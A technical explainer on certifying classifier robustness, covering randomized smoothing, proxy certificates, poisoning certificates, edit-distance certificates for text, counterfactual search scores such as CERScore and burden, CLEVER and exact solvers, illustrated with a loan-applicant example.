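Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote as the decision. The more one-sided the vote, the further the input can move before the majority changes. The resulting certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but the method works on models of any size or architecture because it doesn't require access to their weights or layers.

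### From noisy votes to a radius

Let f be the original model, or base classifier. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input x. The smoothed model g returns whichever class f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

The winning class, A, gets a share pA of the votes, and the runner-up gets a share pB. If the input moves by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't change much.

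To find out how much, the proof by Cohen and colleagues considers the worst possible f. The votes reveal only that f assigns class A to some region that holds a share pA of the old cloud. That region could have any shape, and the worst shape is the one that keeps the least of the new cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, it consists of the points where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the new density to the old is

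exp((r·t − r²/2)/σ²),

where t is how far a point lies from x in the direction of the move. The ratio rises with t and depends on nothing else. The worst region is therefore a half-space: everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

The rest is arithmetic. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.885) is about 1.2. A half-space that holds a share pA of the old cloud has its boundary σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. The move brings the centre of the cloud r closer to that boundary, and A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same argument the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A still wins if the first number exceeds the second, which holds for every r below

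R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). R is an ℓ2 distance because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. For any move longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would have a different majority class after the move.

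### The loan applicant again

Take the applicant at (1, 0.5) and noise with σ = 0.25. The lender refuses when savings fall to 0.2, which is 0.30 below the applicant's savings, or 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. The model therefore approves a share Φ(1.2) = 0.885 of the noisy copies, and the formula gives 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30. This equals the true radius, because the boundary near this applicant is flat and the model really does have the worst-case shape. (The boundary also has a corner, but too far away to affect the vote noticeably.)

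A certifier has to estimate pA by counting. Suppose the model approves 885 of 1,000 noisy copies. The true share might be lower than 0.885, so the certifier uses a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for proportions. At 95% confidence, the share is at least 0.867. The certified radius is then 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.867), or about 0.28.

### The certificate covers the vote, not the original model

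Suppose a programming error makes the lender's model refuse anyone with savings between 0.489 and 0.491. The applicant at 0.5 is now 0.009 away from a refusal. But only about 3 in 1,000 noisy copies fall in that range, so the number of approvals drops from 885 to 882 and the certified radius from 0.278 to 0.274. The certificate is still valid, because the majority vote for an applicant with savings of 0.49 is still an approval. A lender who certifies the vote but makes decisions with the original model has no guarantee.

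Smoothing builds a new model and certifies that model, whereas the proofs in the previous section apply to the unmodified network. The lender therefore has to use the vote for every decision, which requires extra runs of the network.

The vote can also only be estimated by sampling. When the top two classes are close, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains to avoid returning the wrong one. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just short of the certified radius, which may bring the vote near a tie and force an abstention even though the majority class stays the same.

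### How many votes a large radius needs

The number of votes limits the certified radius, even for a model that gives the same answer everywhere. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on pA, with error rate α, is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and an error rate of 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

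More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes inputs harder to recognise. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.00. The best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was 37%, while LipNeXt later proved 22.4% without sampling. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, using 100 votes to guess each image's winning class and 100,000 fresh votes to bound that class's share. Using the same votes for both steps would have biased the bound upwards. Each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics card. A plain prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images.

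Lecuyer and co-workers had already used this method to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. They proved a smaller radius with tools from differential privacy, a theory of data protection. The 2019 paper proved the exact radius.

The theorem holds for any f, but if a model has never seen noisy inputs, its votes usually vary so much that little can be certified. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy falls sharply without noise in training, and report that certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 model runs per input. They replace most of these runs with a formula that approximates how noise spreads through the network. This reduces computation by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The confidence bound accounts for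 error in sampling from the approximation, but the certificate also depends on how closely the approximation matches the real vote.

Another remedy is to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, remove noise from each copy with a diffusion model and then classify it with a large vision transformer. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes, this pipeline has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 55.2% at a radius of 0.25, 51.6% at 0.5 and 48.2% at 0.75. Deterministic proofs for transformers have not come close to these figures.

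Averaging can also produce unrealistic predictions. If a self-driving car's model predicts that an oncoming car will either turn or wait, the average of the two is a path that no driver would take. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) groups the noisy predictions, then smooths each group separately. In a drone-control test, this cut collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method.

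### Discarded votes

Some systems discard noisy copies that look unrealistic or on which the model has low confidence, and count only the rest. The ordinary formula is then unsafe. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine copies in ten and finds 90% agreement among those it keeps. The half-space proof applies to the event that a copy is both kept and given the winning label, which has a probability of only 0.09. It doesn't apply to the 90%, because the share of copies kept changes as the input moves.

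In Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample, with one feature and σ = 1, the input lies 0.10 from the decision boundary. With the vote share among retained inputs, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19. With the joint probabilities of being retained and voting for each class, it gives exactly 0.10. They also found label changes inside the radii computed from the vote share for a publicly released filter. Using the vote share is safe if the retained inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, but the inputs retained by a confidence filter often don't.

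### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with the number of features

An ℓ2 certificate also yields an ℓ∞ certificate. A change of up to ε in each of d features has an ℓ2 size of at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of about a third of one brightness step, far below the 8 steps of the usual threat model.

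Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but three papers from 2020 largely ruled this out for ℓ∞. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each feature, and a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d features. Moving every feature by ε shifts the sum by εd, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The ratio of the shift to the noise, ε√d/σ, therefore grows with the number of features. As a result, the largest ℓ∞ radius that one can certify from the vote shares shrinks as 1/√d for any independent noise.

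Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They prove that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the features. Smoothing can therefore do little better than dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise obscures the picture when the image is large enough. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, derive similar limits geometrically. They treat smoothing as a map from inputs to noise distributions and ask when such a map can preserve distances reasonably well.

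These results apply only to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the observed vote shares, including Kumar and colleagues' artificial classifier that adds up all the pixels. A method that used facts about a particular network could in principle certify more, but it would no longer treat the model as a black box.

It is less clear whether ℓ2 certificates also shrink as the dimension d grows. Cohen and colleagues argue that they need not, since a larger image of the same scene tolerates more noise before it becomes unrecognisable. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius does shrink, citing an upper limit on it with a factor of 1/√d. But that factor multiplies the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel. The remaining limit is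 roughly 5σ in any dimension, which is above what 100,000 votes can certify.

### Proxy certificates

Two thousand runs for one decision is too many for most services. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute. Their proxy certificate, ProxC, adds noise to the input once, runs the model once, and approves if the score of the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. A high score on one noisy copy proves nothing about that input. The guarantee comes from how the operator sets λ:

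1. The operator collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the service will receive, and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Only inputs that fail it can become false approvals.
2. For each possible λ, the operator counts how many of these failed inputs the proxy would approve, adds 1 to the count, and divides by the number of inputs plus 1. The extra 1 stands for the next, unseen input.
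3. The operator picks the lowest λ that keeps this rate below a reduced tolerance. For an overall tolerance of 5%, a radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the reduced figure is 1.60%.

The third step uses the half-space bound again. If the proxy wrongly approves 1.60% of clean inputs, an attacker who moves each input by up to 0.25 can raise that rate to at most 5%. To keep the same 5% limit at a radius of 0.5, the proxy can wrongly approve at most 0.41% of clean inputs, and the operator needs at least 244 calibration inputs before the proxy can approve anything.

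The main comparison uses 2,048 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 network and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The certified ratio is the share of inputs that receive a certificate, whether or not the prediction is correct:

| Method | Guarantee holds | Certified ratio | False approvals | Runs to certify | Runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | For each input | 70.06% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
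| Proxy alone | On average | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, with smoothing when it refuses | On average | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

The proxy cuts the computation for certification by a factor of 1,950, but the service still needs a vote of 50 noisy copies to choose the label, so the total computation per decision falls by a factor of about 39. A variant takes the label from the same single run, but its guarantee covers only that randomised answer, not a fixed prediction.

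The method in the third row certifies more inputs than full smoothing because its total includes false approvals, which add 2.29 to smoothing's 70.06. Zargarbashi and colleagues count an approval as false whenever full smoothing would have refused the input. Some of these inputs may be robust anyway, so the true error is probably lower.

In certified accuracy, the proxy alone reaches 48.5%, smoothing 56.1%, and the largest LipNeXt model 41.2% at about the same radius. LipNeXt also needs only a single run and gives a proof for each input, so the proxy's 7-point advantage comes with a much weaker guarantee. The proxy quickly falls behind smoothing at larger radii. Its certified ratio at 0.5 is 29.0%, compared with 54.7% for smoothing, and at 0.75 the proxy certifies no inputs. Using 20,000 runs on each calibration input raises the vision transformer's certified ratio at a radius of 0.5 from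 37.5% to 49.8%.

### What an average guarantee gives up

With smoothing at a 0.1% error rate, every applicant has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a wrong certificate. Mistakes come from the random noise, so a second run with fresh noise would probably expose one. The proxy's 5% is an average over applicants. A lender with 10,000 applicants should expect at most 500 false approvals, but they could all come from one small group. If an applicant's decision is fragile but their score is high, the proxy may give the same false approval every time.

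The measured errors are uneven. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8% of all inputs, within the 2.97% allowed. Because the proxy approved fewer than half of the inputs, they made up 6% of approvals. That share was 12% for cats and deer and 3.8% for ships. Most false approvals had scores just above the threshold. The rate was 10–11% among inputs with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% in the top tenth. Setting a separate threshold for each class would even out the differences between classes, but it requires many more calibration inputs.

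The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, and an operator has just one. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, at radius 0. The false-approval rate averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, so about half of the sets probably exceeded the 5% tolerance. If the clean inputs change over time, the guarantee lapses until the operator recalibrates.

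They suggest using the proxy to audit large datasets, for monitoring, and to decide which inputs should get the full certificate. That seems right, since an auditor who wants to know what share of a lender's decisions are stable loses little by accepting an average. The average is almost useless to an applicant contesting one refusal.

### Tampered training data

Data poisoning changes the examples a model learns from, unlike the attacks described so far, which change the input to a trained model. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes a poisoning attack on randomized smoothing. The attacker chooses extra training examples to make the model's certified radii on a validation set as small as possible after robust training on the clean and poisoned data together. The certificates remain correct for the poisoned model, but they cover only very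 small changes to the input.

A certificate against poisoning has to cover the whole training process. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) defines it as a guarantee that training on any dataset in a stated family around the original will produce a model that classifies a given test input correctly. The method bounds the weights that training could reach at each step. The family can include datasets with accidental errors as well as deliberate tampering.

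In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (ICML 2026), Taheri and Zamani treat training as a system whose weights change at each step, partly at random. They borrow the barrier certificate from control theory, where engineers use it to show that a machine stays out of dangerous states. A barrier is a function that is low at the starting weights and high in the unsafe region, where the model performs badly. If no training step can raise the function's value, training never reaches that region. When the steps are random, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching it.

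Finding such a function by hand is impractical, so Taheri and Zamani train a neural network to serve as the barrier. In an earlier version of the approach, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) fit the network to a finite set of poisoned training runs. Solving an optimisation problem over sampled cases then gives the largest amount of poisoning that can be certified at a stated confidence level. Both papers report results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

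The result is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high confidence the conditions hold for all but a small fraction of cases. This guarantee is weaker against a deliberate attacker, who would look for the cases in that fraction. Exact methods allow no such exceptions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes the tampering, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, which makes the method both sound and complete. The method handles only small problems, but on the small datasets in the paper's experiments, existing incomplete methods certified 0% of test inputs.

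### Choosing changes that an attacker can make

Smoothing usually adds noise to every feature, including those that no attacker can change. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, studies language models that read a written summary of network traffic and decide whether it is an attack. An intruder can set the size of outgoing packets or the destination port, but not how many bytes the server sends back. Li adds noise only to the features the intruder directly controls, which number 14, 25 and 27 in the three datasets.

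The smaller set of 14 features weakens the dimension barrier. Covering a change of 0.05 in each feature requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. Li certifies 55–100% of test samples to the required radius on two datasets, CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021. The threat model also includes changes of 0.15 and 0.30, which would require radii of 0.56 and 1.12 even with 14 features. Li uses only 200 votes per sample because each vote requires a run of a language model. With 200 votes, even a unanimous result certifies a radius of at most about 1.8σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.46, which is too small to cover the larger changes.

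On CIC-IDS-2018, adding noise only to the controllable features cut abstentions from 68% to 8%. Li's control experiments show that the choice of features explains only part of the improvement. The largest gain in certified accuracy, 72 percentage points, was over a model trained with one kind of noise and certified with another. Compared with a model trained and certified with noise on all features, the gain on CIC-IDS-2018 was 4 to 19 points. Adding noise to randomly selected features, again in both training and certification, worked about as well as adding it to the controllable ones. Without any noise in training, certified accuracy was 14–33% in three of four tests.

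On the third dataset, RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy also depended heavily on training. It was at most 24% with the standard two noisy copies per training example. With four copies, it rose to 76% for one language model and 69% for the other.

Even so, the choice of features determines what the certificate covers. Li leaves out features that an intruder can influence only indirectly, such as the average timing of a whole connection. An intruder who slows down an attack to shift those averages is outside the threat model, and the certificate gives no guarantee against that attack, whatever its radius.

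### Counting changes in edited tokens

Text has no natural ℓ2 distance, so certificates for language models often count edits. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. CERT-ED (Huang et al., 2024) deletes each token with probability q, instead of adding Gaussian noise, and takes a vote over the model's predictions on the shortened texts.

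If an attacker replaces r tokens, random deletion removes all of them with probability qʳ, leaving the same text as it would have without the attack. The winning class can therefore lose at most 1 − qʳ of the vote. With q = 0.9 and a unanimous vote, the winner keeps more than half the vote for up to six replacements, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. However, at this deletion rate the model has to classify each text from about a tenth of its tokens.

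Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this certificate and their proxy on AG News, a set of news items in four topics, with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model. The smoothing figures cover any mix of edits, while those for the proxy cover insertions only:

| Edited tokens | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | False approvals, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 1.5% |
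| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

A guarantee against two or three edits covers a typing error or a swapped synonym, but not a paraphrase or an instruction hidden in a document for a chatbot to read, because these change far more tokens. An edit count also ignores meaning. Inserting "not" into a film review is one edit, but it can reverse the review's meaning, and a certificate that the predicted label stays the same then guarantees an error. This is less of a problem when classifying news by topic, because few single words change what an article is about. The method also needs a short list of possible answers to vote on, which a model that writes free text does not have.

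## Nearest counterfactuals found by search and the scores built on them

A certificate gives a lower bound on the robustness radius, and a counterfactual gives an upper bound. A search program can often find a counterfactual without access to the model's weights.

### The original search objective

The standard formulation comes from a legal debate over whether European data-protection law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people a small change that would have altered the outcome. A refused applicant might learn that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this advice without understanding the model, and the lender doesn't have to disclose how the model works.

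To find such an input x′ for a person x, the method minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired score and d is a distance. The squared term penalises missing the target, and the distance term penalises moving far. The program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves. The optimiser can stop at a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

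The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual a search finds. In one demonstration, Wachter and colleagues used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the closest inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the plain squared distance led to a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in them adds little to this distance.

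Wachter and colleagues then divided the size of each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median, and added up the results. With this weighted ℓ1 distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. An ℓ1 distance tends to favour changes to only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

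For both Black students in the demonstration, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### CERTIFAI's genetic search

Wachter and colleagues' optimiser follows gradients, which decision trees don't provide. CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm instead and needs only the model's decisions:

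1. The program draws random inputs and keeps those that the model classifies differently from x. The population size is the square of the number of features, up to 30,000.
2. It gives each candidate c a fitness of 1/d(x, c) and selects the fittest.
3. It changes some feature values at random (mutation) and swaps values between candidates (crossover).
4. It discards new candidates that receive the same decision as x, then repeats the process for a set number of generations. The closest candidate becomes the counterfactual.

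For the loan applicant at (1, 0.5), an early population might include refusals at (0.9, 0.1) and (1, −0.3). Crossover can combine the savings of the first with the income of the second to give (1, 0.1). A mutation might then raise savings to 0.19, where the score is −0.02, still a refusal. A search that ends early might return (0.9, 0.1), at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.40, while a longer one might return (1, 0.19), at 0.31. Both distances are upper bounds on the true radius of 0.30, but a user cannot tell from either run how far its distance is from the true radius.

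In the 2020 version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the nearest point, but argue that any practical method for arbitrary black-box models has the same weakness. The search can also take a lot of computation. For the MNIST digits, they treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature and ran 30,000 candidates for 1,000 generations, or up to 30 million model evaluations per image.

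For tabular data, CERTIFAI's distance combines the weighted ℓ1 distance for numerical features with a matching distance for categorical ones. The 2019 version weights the two parts by the share of features of each kind, whereas the 2020 version adds them unweighted, so the same counterfactual can have a different distance in each version. For images, the distance is 1/SSIM, where SSIM (the structural similarity index) rates how alike two pictures look, from 0 to 1. Two identical pictures therefore have a distance of 1, not 0. None of these distances can be compared directly with a certificate in ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

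Users can lock features, limit their ranges and request several counterfactuals that change different features. Without such constraints, the program's recommendation for one patient at risk of diabetes was to reduce their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1; with constraints, it was to lower glucose from 115 to 71.

Constraints make counterfactual advice more useful, but they can make a model appear more robust than it is. They exclude inputs from the search, so the nearest permitted counterfactual may be much further away than the nearest counterfactual of any kind. For example, a constraint might exclude a body mass index of 10.1 because nobody should aim for it, but a typing error could still put that number into the model.

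### What an average of upper bounds can show

CERScore, the robustness score in CERTIFAI, is the average distance between inputs and their counterfactuals:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)],

where c* is the closest counterfactual that the search found. Sharma and colleagues interpret a higher score as greater robustness. For comparisons across datasets, a normalised version, NCERScore, divides the average by the typical distance between two inputs of the same class.

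Each distance in the average is at least as large as the radius at that input, so CERScore is an upper bound on the average radius. It gives no guarantee for any single input. Ten applicants whose counterfactuals are 0.50 away on average could include nine at 0.555 and one at 0.005. Even if all ten distances were exact, the average would not show that a change of 0.005 could reverse one applicant's approval.

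A weak search can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the average radius is 0.30 for model A and 0.35 for model B. If the search finds counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.40 for A and 0.36 for B, A receives the higher score although B is more robust. The search may well perform differently on different kinds of model, because a decision tree's boundary consists of flat steps and a neural network's can bend.

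Sharma and colleagues compare the robustness of classifiers using NCERScore. On a diabetes dataset, a decision tree scored 0.074, a support vector machine 0.387 and a neural network 0.486. On breast cancer data, the scores were 0.081, 0.121 and 0.124 respectively. They conclude that the neural network is the most robust on every dataset tested, but its lead of 0.003 over the support vector machine on the breast cancer data is weak evidence without a confidence interval.

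### Checking the reported experiments

The main test of CERScore covers three ImageNet networks. Sharma and colleagues sampled 50 images from each of 100 classes and searched for counterfactuals in each image's second most likely class. They compared the results with CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound from the network's gradients. The last column below gives the average ℓ2 distance of adversarial examples that Weng and colleagues found on 100 images, using a strong attack that also targeted the second most likely class.

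| Network | CERScore (95% interval) | CLEVER | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 (1.09–1.25) | 0.229 | 0.287 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 (1.06–1.09) | 0.151 | 0.190 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 (1.05–1.08) | 0.137 | 0.212 |

CERScore and CLEVER rank the three networks in the same order, which Sharma and colleagues present as support for CERScore. But three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated scores would agree one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap, and the attack ranks those two in the opposite order.

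The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of images but not for error in the search. Inception-v3's interval is surprisingly wide. If Sharma and colleagues computed it in the usual way from 5,000 separate images, the distances have a standard deviation of about 2.9, although their average is only 0.17 above the minimum of 1. A few extreme images could explain both figures, such as 17 at a distance of about 50 with the rest near 1. Inception-v3's lead might then be due to those images.

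Some of the reported accuracies are implausible. Sharma and colleagues report 99.2% test accuracy on the UCI Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The best of the 16 algorithms listed in the dataset's documentation has an accuracy of about 86%. Gradient-boosted trees, usually among the strongest methods for tabular data, reach about 87%.

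The 99.6% accuracy reported on the diabetes data looks wrong for another reason. A 20% test set from 768 people has about 154 people, so one mistake gives 99.4% and none gives 100%. Three mistakes among all 768 people would give 99.6%. Unless the figure is an average over several runs, it probably includes the training data. The same error could explain the Adult result. Counterfactual distances for a network that has memorised its training data may differ greatly from those for an ordinary model, which matters for the fairness experiments below.

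### Burden and the locked attribute

Burden applies the same average to groups of people. For a group g,

Burden(g) = the average of d(x, c*) over the members of g.

A higher burden means the group's members must change more to get the desired decision. Group fairness metrics usually count decisions, so burden adds a measure of how far refused applicants are from approval. On the Adult data, Sharma and colleagues found higher burdens for people recorded as Black or "Other" than for the remaining racial groups.

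Whether the average includes people who already have the desired decision can change how groups rank on burden. The Adult experiment covers only people with an unfavourable outcome. CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer*, which documents the company's commercial version, includes everyone and assigns a burden of zero to those with a favourable outcome. Suppose a lender refuses 10 of 100 applicants in group A, each 0.5 from approval, and 50 of 100 in group B, each 0.2 from approval. Among refused applicants, A's burden is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. Among all applicants, A's is 0.05 and B's is 0.10.

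A difference in burden can also come from the search. If the program finds worse counterfactuals for a small or unusual group, that group's measured burden rises even if the model treats everyone alike. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the fairness of a model from the fairness of its explanations in *Fair Recourse for All*. They train a search program to give groups similar chances of success and a similar choice of options. This may produce fairer advice, but an auditor who used the equalised counterfactuals to measure burden could miss a real difference in how the model treats the groups.

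CERTIFAI also has a fairness test for individuals. The program runs once with a protected attribute, such as race, locked and once with it unlocked. Sharma and colleagues ran this test on 100 people with unfavourable predictions and show three results:

| Person | Attribute | Distance, locked | Distance, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Gender | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Race | 1.23 | 1.23 |

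The distances here are the inverses of the reported fitness values. Sharma and colleagues interpret the first two results as evidence of unfairness and the third as evidence of fairness.

Unlocking an attribute adds inputs to the search and removes none, so the true nearest distance can only shrink or stay the same. Only the size of the change is therefore informative. Because the search starts from random candidates, two runs with identical settings can differ. A useful comparison would repeat both searches many times and also unlock a feature that the model ignores. Gaps as large as the first two may well remain after such a check, but Sharma and colleagues don't report one.

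The third result is not evidence of fairness, for the reason Wachter and colleagues gave. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.1 from the score of everyone in one group. A member of that group with an income of 1 then needs savings above 0.25 instead of 0.20. Changing the group label would reduce the savings needed by 0.05, but if that change counts as a distance of 1, the nearest counterfactual keeps the label. The locked and unlocked distances are then equal, although the model penalises every member of the group.

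### CLEVER, an estimate that is neither bound

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by a proven limit on how fast the margin can change. CLEVER replaces this limit with an estimate for the region around one input. It samples 500 batches of 1,024 points in that region and records the largest gradient size in each batch. According to extreme value theory, these maxima should approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution if the gradient is bounded. CLEVER uses the upper endpoint of this distribution as the estimated limit. The score is the margin divided by that endpoint, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

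On the original loan score, CLEVER gives the exact radius. Every gradient near the applicant at (1, 0.5) has an ℓ1 norm of 2, the relevant measure for ℓ∞ changes, so the result is 0.6/2 = 0.30. But if the model has the fault described earlier, it refuses anyone with savings between 0.489 and 0.491. The score drops suddenly only at the two edges of that band, which random points almost never hit. The largest sampled gradient norm is therefore still 2, and CLEVER still gives 0.30, although the true radius is now 0.009.

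Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised a more general version of this objection. His example adds a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels before the network processes it. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, so a fragile model would get a CLEVER score indicating high robustness. CLEVER's theory excludes the staircase because it is not Lipschitz continuous, so Goodfellow replaced the steps with very steep ramps, which the theory covers but random samples will still miss.

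This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model lacks the useful gradients that an attack needs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already found, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on it. Goodfellow adds that numerical rounding can unintentionally have the same effect, and that CLEVER, which estimates a bound without proving one, gives no warning when this happens.

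Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who can see the whole network. Such a designer can run the staircase as usual but ignore it when computing gradients, since its output is close to its input. When they tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images, masking no longer raised the score. For the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without a masking layer, 0.102 with coarser colour values and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

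The reply addresses masking layers the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. His point about silent failures still holds, because an evaluator can't correct for an unknown fault.

The original experiments also show that CLEVER isn't a lower bound. For 15–25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, the score was larger than the distance to an adversarial example that an attack had found. The true radius for that image and class is therefore smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small, and for the other two ImageNet networks it occurred on at most 4% of images. The true percentages may be higher, because the attack may have missed closer examples. CLEVER isn't an upper bound either, since it produces no input with a different decision.

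Weng and colleagues also propose a second-order version for smooth networks, which takes curvature into account. If b is the size of the gradient at the input and a is the largest curvature nearby, a change of size r can lower a margin γ by at most b·r + a·r²/2. Setting this equal to γ gives

r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a.

The formula gives a guarantee if a is exact, but the program estimates a by sampling. The extra term made little difference on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the two versions gave average scores of 0.024 and 0.026 for the second most likely class, compared with an attack distance of 0.101.

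### Exact nearest counterfactuals

If a solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, the upper and lower bounds meet. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi et al., 2019) does this with a method called MACE, which translates the model, the distance and any constraints into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. The solver either returns a counterfactual, which gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, or proves that none exists within that distance, which gives a lower bound.

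For the loan applicant, the search could start with the refusal at 0.40. The solver finds no refusal within 0.20 but finds one within 0.30. It finds none within 0.25 or 0.275, and each further query halves the remaining gap. Nine queries in all narrow the radius to within 0.001. Carlini and colleagues used the same approach with a neural-network verifier to find minimal adversarial examples.

Despite its name, MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations) needs the model's full formula, whereas CERTIFAI needs only the model's decisions. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that MACE found closer counterfactuals than earlier optimisation methods. Brughmans and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, note that MACE always finds a counterfactual but that its solver is slow. They left it out of their comparison because its code also restricts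 how users can encode categories.

Exact methods suit tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Their scores are constant within each box of inputs and jump at the edges, so gradients are useless. An integer program can describe the ensemble with switches that are either 0 or 1:

- Each threshold has a switch that records which side of it the input is on.
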